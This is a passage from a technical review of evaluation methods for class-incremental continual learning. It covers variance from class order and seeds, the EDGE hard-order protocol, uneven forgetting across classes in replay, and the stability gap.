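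Pairing can also make an estimate less precise. *Affect and Effect* (2026) tested methods for recognising emotions from brain recordings, adding one person's data at a time. It reports each method's score on the same five orders of people, with a fixed random seed. Elastic weight consolidation scored 0.1 points below plain training, which has no countermeasure against forgetting. The interval for this difference was ± 4.2 points with pairing and ± 7.5 without. Memory aware synapses, another weight penalty, scored 1.9 points below plain training, but pairing widened the interval from ± 9.1 points to ± 11.9 because the method did well on different orders from plain training. All of these methods averaged below the 25% accuracy of random guessing, so much of the variation may be noise.

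Zhou and colleagues checked whether their ranking of methods depended on seed 1993. They repeated one CIFAR-100 test, with 50 classes in the first task and five in each later one, using the seeds 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. They report that the ranking stayed the same. With seed 1993, methods next to each other in this test's ranking were only 0.7 to 1.7 points apart in average incremental accuracy. The stable ranking therefore suggests that the differences between methods vary much less from seed to seed than their scores do.

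Five orders are a small sample. If two methods were equally good, one of them would win on all five orders one time in 16. The check also covers only one split of one dataset. It is good evidence that seed 1993 did not create the ranking in that test, but weaker evidence about which of two methods is better when the gap between them is small.

Li and colleagues point out that if one method wins on every order, it also wins on average, however the orders are weighted. If each method wins on some orders, the ranking depends on the weights. Their traffic study compared the best algorithm's lead on each order with the variation between repeated runs. For error on newly learned tasks and for backward transfer, the lead was larger than that variation in only 2 to 11 of the 24 orders, depending on the measure. For final error, it was larger in 16 or 17.

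The number of orders for a comparison should depend on the smallest difference worth detecting. Bell and Lawrence used pilot runs to calculate that they needed 21 sets of tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expected, then discarded the pilot data. A rough formula for the same chance at the usual 5% significance level is

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\sigma_{A-B}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where Δ is the true difference. If the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a one-point lead takes about 32 orders.

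### Separating class order from other randomness

Two runs with the same class order can still differ. They may start from different weights, shuffle the images within a task differently, or store different exemplars. The variance of a score therefore has two parts, which Li and colleagues write as

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\omega}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[A \mid \omega]\big)}_{\text{between orders}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\xi}(A \mid \omega)\big]}_{\text{within an order}}$$

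Repeating a single order measures only the second part, while running many orders once each measures the sum of the two. A researcher can separate them only by running several orders with several training seeds each, as in this invented example.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 1 |
| Order 2 | 46 | 47 | 45 | 46 | 1 |
| Order 3 | 54 | 51 | 54 | 53 | 3 |
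| Order 4 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 1 |

The average variance within an order is 1.5, so training randomness has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The four order means have a variance of 8.7, of which 1.5/3 = 0.5 is training noise that remains after averaging over three seeds. Subtracting this leaves 8.2, so class order has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points.

These 12 runs are not 12 independent samples of the class order. Treating them as if they were gives a standard error of 0.8 points for the overall mean, when the correct figure is 1.5. With *k* orders and *m* seeds per order, the variance of the mean is

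$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{order}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k\,m}$$

If the only goal is a precise average, every run should therefore use a new order. In this example, 12 orders with one seed each would reduce the standard error to about 0.9 points. Repeating orders helps to show where the variation comes from.

Many papers can't separate the effect of task order from that of initialization because one seed controls both. *Read Between the Layers* uses the same seed to set the task order and the initial values of the small trainable modules. On most of its datasets, final accuracy barely changed across the five seeds, which suggests that neither source matters much there. The largest variation occurred on a collection of five very different types of image. The paper attributes this variation to the choice of first task, which is plausible, but the different initial values could also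 have contributed.

In *Efficient Non-Exemplar Class-Incremental Learning with Retrospective Feature Synthesis*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of class order and training seed separately. They tried three class orders, then kept the order fixed and tried three seeds. They report that results changed only slightly in both tests. Three values per test are too few to establish which source causes more variation, but varying one at a time is the right design. Bell and Lawrence used a similar design to compare new orders with new seeds.

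The choice of exemplars may add a third source of variation, depending on the selection method. Herding makes no random choices of its own, so its exemplars change only if the network's features do. Random selection and reservoir sampling use random numbers, and a researcher can measure their effect by changing only the buffer's seed. For this many factors, *DECoVaC* (Boquet, Delisle and colleagues, 2019) recommends linear mixed models, which treat a score as an overall mean plus a random shift for each factor and estimate how much each shift varies. These models can also account for differences between runs with identical settings, which occur when the software or hardware is not fully deterministic.

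### What changed between the runs?

A reported standard deviation is hard to interpret unless the paper states what varied between runs. The results of Masana and colleagues seem to allow a comparison between random class orders and a fixed one. The table gives the standard deviation of final accuracy over ten runs, in percentage points.

| | LwF | LUCIR | iCaRL | IL2M | BiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
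| "Random" | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Order from seed 1993 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The average is 2.6 points in both rows. If every run in the first row used a new class order, class order seems to add almost nothing to the ordinary variation between runs. But the paper does not state what changed between the ten runs. It defines "random" as either the dataset's original order or a permutation from one seed, so the first row may also describe a single order run ten times. In that case, both rows measure the same kind of noise, and their similarity is not evidence about the effect of class order.

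The variation between runs with one fixed order could have several causes. Masana and colleagues chose each method's settings using the first three tasks. If they repeated that search for every run, the settings may have differed as well as the initial weights. Even if the "random" row does contain ten different orders, ten runs are too few to show that iCaRL's results vary more with random orders (3.7 points) than with a fixed one (2.6 points).

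## What does an average over random class orders hide?

Two methods can have the same average over random class orders but differ in how badly they do on the worst orders, how evenly they forget the old classes, and how far their accuracy drops in the middle of training. Sampling more orders helps reveal only the first of these differences. If real classes don't arrive at random, even a precise average may describe a situation that no user will face.

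### How likely a sample is to include a bad order

Here, an order is bad for a method if the method's accuracy on it is in the lowest 5% across all possible orders. The chance that *n* random orders include at least one bad order is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Orders sampled | Chance of including one of the worst 5% | Chance of including one of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
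| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |

A researcher needs to sample 299 random class orders for a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 1%. As with estimating the mean, the sample size needed doesn't depend on how many orders are possible.

Even when the sample includes a bad order, the average hides it. If one order in ten scores 15 points below the rest, the mean falls by only 1.5 points. Papers could report the lowest score and the number of orders alongside the mean, since the lowest of 50 scores will usually be lower than the lowest of three. The 50 random task sequences in *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* had a 92% chance of including at least one of the worst 5% of possible sequences. Results varied between those 50 sequences by 2% to 22%, depending on the method and the type of data.

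Accuracy on the worst orders can also be estimated without sampling any of them. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the lowest 5% lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. With ten orders and a standard deviation of 4 points, this estimate of the cutoff has a standard error of about 2 points. But the estimate depends on the accuracies being normally distributed, and Lai and colleagues report a near-normal shape after a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the accuracies to whatever power makes them look most normal. On CIFAR-100 the power was 7.2 for iCaRL and 11.9 for L2P. Powers that far above 1 suggest that the untransformed accuracies have a longer tail on the low side, in which case the normal formula overestimates accuracy on the worst orders.

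### Every order of a six-class problem

Lai and colleagues made the problem small enough to run every class order. They divided the first six classes of CIFAR-100 into three tasks of two classes each, which gives 90 orders, and did the same with ImageNet-R. Methods without pretraining used an 18-layer network, and those with a buffer kept up to 20 images per class. The table gives the lowest and highest final accuracy on CIFAR-100, in percent. The last column is for their own protocol, EDGE, which also uses three orders but chooses two of them deliberately.

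| Method | All 90 orders | Three usual seeds | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 12.5–39.0 | 26.2–27.5 | 12.5–28.2 |
| FOSTER | 16.0–38.3 | 20.7–23.5 | 16.7–30.2 |
| DER | 16.8–45.5 | 24.2–34.2 | 26.4–41.3 |
| MEMO | 21.8–56.7 | 36.5–51.2 | 35.7–56.7 |
| iCaRL | 36.3–53.3 | 43.0–43.0 | 38.5–43.3 |
| L2P, pretrained | 71.8–92.5 | 83.8–87.3 | 72.8–92.0 |
| RanPAC, pretrained | 98.5–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 | 98.7–98.8 |

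For elastic weight consolidation, scores differ by 1.3 points across the three usual seeds but by 26.5 points across all 90 orders. Judged by its lowest score over the three seeds, DER looks riskier than elastic weight consolidation, but its worst result over all 90 orders is four points better. RanPAC's best and worst results differ by only two test images out of 600, as one would expect from a method whose output layer doesn't depend on the order.

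On ImageNet-R, the worst results of all six methods trained from scratch lie between 10.1% and 12.9%. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty of the sequence limits performance there, regardless of the method's design. A simpler reading is that the networks had failed altogether. These results are all below the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six classes, so they are no basis for comparing the methods' designs.

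The small problem doesn't represent the usual benchmark well, either. With the three usual seeds, DER scored between 24% and 34% on six classes of CIFAR-100, but between 58% and 60% on all 100. FOSTER scored 21% to 24% on six classes and 48% to 51% on 100. Six classes should be much easier to tell apart than 100, so these networks must have trained poorly, probably because they learned their first features from only two classes and 1,000 images. Poorly trained networks may well be more sensitive to the order. DER's scores varied by ten points across the three seeds on the small problem, but by only about two on the full benchmark.

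### Could chance explain the wide ranges?

Lai and colleagues report one score per order, so their ranges combine the effect of the order with ordinary variation between runs. Ninety draws from a normal distribution span about 4.9 standard deviations on average, so iCaRL's range of 17 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4. The table shows how much of the range would remain without the variation between repeated runs of the same order.

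| Standard deviation between runs of one order | Range due to order alone |
|---|---|
| 1 point | about 16 points |
| 2 points | about 14 points |
| 3 points | about 8 points |

In the ten-task experiments of Masana and colleagues, iCaRL's final accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.6 points when the class order was fixed. If the standard deviation were the same with six classes, which it may not be, the order alone would account for a range of about 11 points. The lowest of 90 noisy scores is partly bad luck, so iCaRL would probably score above 36.3% if its worst order were run again.

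*PatchAdaNet* (Aouaidjia, Duan and colleagues, 2026) varied seeds and class orders separately for a method that stores no images. On CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, the average accuracy of one version of the network ranged from 17.9% to 28.5% over 15 seeds with the same class order, but only from 28.8% to 31.9% over five class orders with the same seed. In a transformer version, seeds and orders mattered about equally, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.0 points. On CIFAR-10, the order mattered more in both versions. These comparisons are rough because the seed and order experiments seem to differ in other ways. On miniImageNet, the first version averaged 51.6% across seeds and 20.5% across orders, a gap too large for class order to explain. Still, the ten-point spread with a fixed order is reason enough to repeat some orders with different seeds before attributing a wide range to class order.

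### Choosing a hard order on purpose

EDGE, short for Extreme case-based Distribution & Generalization Evaluation, replaces the three random orders with an easy order, a hard order and a random one. It needs only the names of the classes:

1. CLIP's text encoder turns each class name into a vector. The cosine between two vectors measures how similar the classes are.
2. For the hard order, the program puts similar classes in the same task, so that apples and pears arrive together. It begins with the task least similar to all the others and keeps adding the task least similar to those already placed.
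3. For the easy order, it spreads similar classes over different tasks and adds the most similar task each time.
4. The researcher runs both orders and a random one, then reports the mean and standard deviation of the three scores.

The program tries several ways of clustering the classes and keeps the order with the most extreme value of

$$S = \frac{K}{(K-1)N}\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\;\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{task }i}\;\sum_{c'\in\,\text{task }i+1}\text{sim}(c,c')$$

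where *N* is the number of classes and *K* the number of tasks. A low value of *S* means that neighbouring tasks have little in common. For 100 classes, the search takes about half a second.

The best evidence for EDGE comes from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. L2P's accuracy was 58.5% on EDGE's hard order and 72.3% on its easy one. Lai and colleagues then ran L2P on 600 random orders. Only six gave lower accuracy than the hard order, the lowest at 57.6%, and none gave higher accuracy than the easy one. With EASE, whose accuracy varies much less, four of more than 400 random orders fell below EDGE's hard order and one rose above its easy order. EDGE chose its orders before any training, so chance can't explain these results. Class order does affect these methods, and for them the class names are enough to find an order close to the worst.

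For replay methods trained from scratch on all of CIFAR-100, EDGE found much less variation between class orders. The table gives the lowest and highest final accuracy over three orders.

| Method and dataset | Three random orders | EDGE |
|---|---|---|
| L2P, CUB | 66.2–68.6 | 59.8–76.0 |
| MOS, CUB | 88.9–89.4 | 87.7–90.2 |
| RanPAC, CUB | 89.3–89.8 | 89.3–89.9 |
| iCaRL, CIFAR-100 | 36.6–41.5 | 34.2–40.6 |
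| DER, CIFAR-100 | 57.6–59.7 | 56.4–60.2 |
| MEMO, CIFAR-100 | 55.2–58.5 | 55.0–59.0 |
| FOSTER, CIFAR-100 | 48.4–51.5 | 49.2–51.2 |

MOS, another method for pretrained networks, scores within half a point of RanPAC when averaged over three random class orders. Under EDGE, its best result is slightly higher than RanPAC's, but its worst is 1.6 points lower, so a user who cares about the worst case would choose RanPAC.

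EDGE's ranges for iCaRL, DER and MEMO are only slightly wider than those from random orders, and its range for FOSTER is narrower. One possible reason is that EDGE's hard order isn't hard for every method. Masana and colleagues found that iCaRL did slightly better than with a random order when easily confused classes were next to each other, which usually puts them in the same task. Lai and colleagues offer a proof that less similar tasks lead to larger errors, but it uses an error formula for linear regression. In their six-class data, accuracy rises with similarity for most methods but not all.

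In the 90-order problem, five or six random orders described the distribution of accuracies about as well as EDGE's three, so EDGE saved two or three runs. With ten to twenty orders, the two approaches gave similar descriptions. EDGE can save hundreds of runs when the goal is to find an extreme order among the 10⁹² of a full benchmark.

### Which parts of the argument hold up

Lai and colleagues present EDGE as a better way to estimate the whole distribution, including its mean. They argue that including a known easy order and a known hard order cuts the number of orders needed from 20,000 to about 50, for a margin of ten points when the two extremes are ten points apart. But random sampling needs far fewer than 20,000 orders to estimate the mean. And if every order scores within the same ten-point range, any single order is already within ten points of the mean, so one run would be enough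 to meet that margin.

Averaging two extremes with a random order also gives a biased estimate of the mean. If *A*₊ and *A*₋ are the expected accuracies on the easy and hard orders, the expected average is

$$\frac{A_+ + A_- + \mu}{3}$$

which equals μ only if the extremes lie equally far above and below it. Suppose the mean over all orders is 50%, the easy order scores 60% and the hard one 30%. EDGE's average will then be 46.7% on expectation, however often the researcher repeats it.

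The usual protocol tends to understate the standard deviation, while EDGE overstates it because it selects extreme orders by design. For L2P on CUB, three random orders gave a standard deviation of 1.0 points and EDGE gave 6.7. Scores across the 600 random orders all fell between 57.6% and 72.3%, which for a roughly normal distribution means a standard deviation of at most about 2.4, so EDGE's estimate was further off than the one from three random orders.

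Even so, three random class orders will usually miss the easiest and hardest ones, and their average doesn't show how a method performs on a hard order. Testing a hard order chosen by class similarity takes little extra compute. Its score belongs in a separate column, next to the average over random orders.

### Some classes lose far more than others

The score for one class order is already an average over classes. Suppose two old classes both started at 80% accuracy, and one is now at 72% and the other at 25%. Their average of 48.5% hides the fact that accuracy fell by 8 points on one class and 55 on the other.

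Tamajo and colleagues measured how common such gaps are in plain replay when every old class has the same number of stored images. They drew random class orders of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in which each task introduced 10%, 20% or 50% of the classes, and kept 8%, 20% or 40% of each class's images in the buffer. For each combination they sampled 40 second tasks and, unless two tasks had used up all the classes, 40 third tasks. That made 1,200 in total. They defined the forgetting of a class as the share of its original accuracy that it had lost:

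$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{A_{\text{first}} - A_{\text{now}}}{A_{\text{first}}}$$

In the example, the two classes have forgotten 0.10 and 0.69. The table gives two average gaps in this measure.

| | Most forgotten class minus least forgotten | More forgotten half of the classes minus the other half |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, after task 2 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100, after task 3 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
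| Tiny ImageNet, after task 2 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Tiny ImageNet, after task 3 | 0.71 | 0.27 |

In 12% of the sampled tasks, accuracy on the least forgotten class rose slightly above its level when the class was new, even though the network could no longer train on most of that class's images. Some of the spread is measurement error, especially on Tiny ImageNet, where an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of 6.5 points because there are only 50 test images per class.

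Tamajo and colleagues conclude that the imbalance grows with each task, but the growth they measured may come from the larger number of old classes. Without the runs that introduced half the classes at once, the gap between the extreme classes on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.55 after the second task to 0.62 after the third. By then there were twice as many old classes, and the extremes of a larger group are usually further apart. If forgetting were normally distributed with the same spread in both tasks, doubling the number of classes would by itself raise the expected gap from about 0.53 to 0.63. The gap between the two halves, which isn't inflated by the number of classes in this way, hardly changed.

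### Why replay protects some classes better

To explain the differences, Tamajo and colleagues compare each part of the training gradient with what an old class would need. Let *G_c* be the gradient of the loss on all the original images of class *c*. For any other gradient *v*, they define its interference with *c* as

$$I_c(v) = -\frac{\langle v, G_c\rangle}{\lVert G_c\rVert}$$

A positive value means that a small training step based on *v* raises the loss on class *c*. Splitting the replay gradient into parts and adding up the interference from each part over a whole task gives three coefficients per class. Because full gradients would take too long to compute, interference is measured only at the output layer, once per pass over the data. The last two columns give the average rank correlation between each coefficient and forgetting.

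| Coefficient | The gradient *v* | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-induced bias | the class's stored images, minus all its original images | 0.86–0.88 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Cross-class bias | the same difference for each other old class | 0.19–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 |
| New-dataset interference | the new images' effect on the class's own output weights | 0.65–0.75 | 0.46–0.53 |
| All three in a linear model | – | 0.88–0.91 | 0.72–0.77 |

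The strongest predictor is thus how badly a class's stored images represent the rest of its images. This explains less than it seems to. Once the network has memorised the stored maple photos, their gradient is close to zero, so the difference *v* is close to −*G_c* and the interference is close to the length of *G_c*. That length is large when the network fits the original maple photos poorly. The coefficient then measures forgetting on the training images, which we would expect to correlate with forgetting on the test images. The coefficients predict almost as well when computed from only the early part of a task, which is more informative because it suggests that the damage becomes visible early.

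Tamajo and colleagues also repeated individual tasks with the same buffer, seed and starting weights but different new classes, which gives some evidence about causes. When the new classes interfered more with an old class, that class's stored images also became a worse substitute for its full data, with average correlations between 0.40 and 0.76. Stored maple photos may therefore be a worse substitute for the full maple data when the model learns oaks than when it learns bicycles.

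It is hard to protect vulnerable classes by storing more of their images, because the program fills the buffer before it knows which classes come next. Tamajo and colleagues suggest balancing the interference from new classes during training instead. They don't test such a method, and computing their strongest coefficient requires the old data that a class-incremental learner no longer has.

Averaging over class orders can hide the imbalance in accuracy between classes, even in per-class results. If accuracy is 80% on maples and 20% on bears in one order, and the reverse in another, both classes average 50%. The gap between classes therefore has to be calculated within each run before averaging over runs.

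### Accuracy between the tests

The usual protocol tests the network only after it has finished each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested it after every update and found what they call the stability gap. When a new task begins, accuracy on old classes drops sharply, then partly recovers before the task ends.

They ran experience replay on miniImageNet in 20 tasks of five classes. After the last task, the average accuracy was 32.9%. For each old task they also recorded the lowest accuracy at any moment since the network had learned it, and these minimums averaged 0.5%. Almost every old task had thus been close to zero at some point. They combine this with the accuracy on the current task, *a*(*k*, *k*), to get a worst-case accuracy:

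$$\text{worst case} = \frac{1}{k}\,a(k,k) + \Big(1-\frac{1}{k}\Big)\times\text{average minimum on old tasks}$$

The result was 4.1%, and the formula implies that the network got about 73% right on the newest task. Accuracy on the old tasks may have reached its lowest points at different times, so the network's overall accuracy may never have fallen to 4.1%. Testing every 1,000 updates instead of after each one raised the figure to 7.1%, because it missed the deepest drops.

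De Lange and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in gradient size. At the end of a task, the network fits its stored images almost perfectly, so their gradients are near zero. The new images have large gradients, which almost entirely determine the first few weight updates. These updates lower the scores of old classes until the network misclassifies the stored images. The gradients of those images then grow, and the network relearns them. On this account, replay preserves old classes partly by retraining the network on them after it has forgotten them.

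The gap also grows when successive tasks differ more. De Lange and colleagues trained a model on three tasks of handwritten digits, each rotated further than the last, and increased the rotation per task from 10 to 80 degrees. The final average accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the average minimum accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%, so testing only at the end of each task would have missed most of the effect.

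A bigger buffer doesn't prevent the drop. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, found the same drop when the network replayed all the old data at every stage. Their experiment added new types of image rather than new classes, but *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) also reports drops under joint training in class-incremental tests. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found them in reinforcement learning. So even with an ideal loss function, training can pass through weights that are bad for the old classes on its way to the minimum.

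Training could probably take a better path, since earlier work found that the weights before and after such training are often connected by a line along which the loss on old tasks stays low. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven tried to follow such a path by combining replay with the gradient constraints of GEM, but saw no clear and consistent benefit. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) substantially reduced the temporary drop with a simpler method. It gives new examples a weight of zero in the loss when a task begins and raises that weight steadily to its normal value over a fixed number of updates. The 2025 paper on joint training reduced the drop by briefly increasing the effective size of the updates while rescaling the weights.

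Whether the gap matters depends on how people use the network. Someone who trains on a new task offline can keep the previous version in service until the new one is ready, so only the accuracy at the end of the task counts. A robot that learns while it works has to use the network during training, when its accuracy may drop. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls the data could cause drops on purpose.

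Averaging over more class orders doesn't reveal these drops in accuracy, because they come at the start of a task in every order and the tests come at the end. Measures that average over time, such as the average anytime accuracy in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, include the drops, but a short drop lowers the average only slightly. If accuracy on an old task is zero for the first 50 updates of a new task and 60% for the next 950, the mean is 57%. A paper that studies these drops should therefore report the minimum accuracy as well.

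### Would real classes arrive in random order?

Lai and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example where nobody controls the order in which classes appear. But an uncontrolled order need not be random. A camera in a forest will probably record maples, oaks and pines in the same week, but never sharks.

Random orders of CIFAR-100 almost never keep all related classes together. The dataset has 20 thematic groups of five classes, such as trees. With ten tasks of ten classes, two given trees share a task in one random order out of 11. All five classes of at least one group share a task in about one order out of 1,500. The chance that every group stays together is about one in 10⁷⁷, so no practical number of random orders will include one that keeps every group together.

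This may not matter much on CIFAR-100. When Masana and colleagues ran the thematic order, all five methods finished within two points of their accuracy on a random order. The effect can be larger when the groups differ more. Aouaidjia and colleagues trained their network on five datasets in sequence, including handwritten digits, house numbers, clothes and CIFAR-10 photographs. Over four orders of the datasets, average accuracy ranged from 26.7% to 66.6% for one version of the network and from 52.1% to 67.6% for the transformer. Part of this variation comes from the early tests, since an order that begins with easy digits starts with a high score. But in one order the first version ended at 8.3%, while the transformer ended at 46.2%. Shuffling the classes of all five datasets together would mix digits and photographs in most tasks and remove the abrupt changes that lowered accuracy.

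Classes also recur in real data. Under the standard definition they never do, so averaging over orders can't show the effect of recurrence. A car that has learned to recognise pedestrians will see more of them every day, so its new data will provide replay of common classes without a buffer. When classes recur like this, the benchmark probably exaggerates how much a network forgets and how much it needs a buffer. It may also direct attention to the wrong classes, because those at risk of being forgotten would be the ones that rarely return, such as snowploughs in summer.

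A researcher who knows something about how the data will arrive can sample orders to match. For example, to imitate related classes arriving together, one could keep CIFAR-100's 20 groups of classes intact, shuffle the groups and put two in each task. This leaves about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ possible orders, but a few dozen random ones would estimate the mean result as precisely as they would for any other set of orders whose results vary as much. To imitate classes that return, researchers have to change the tasks themselves, as in "blurry" class-incremental learning.
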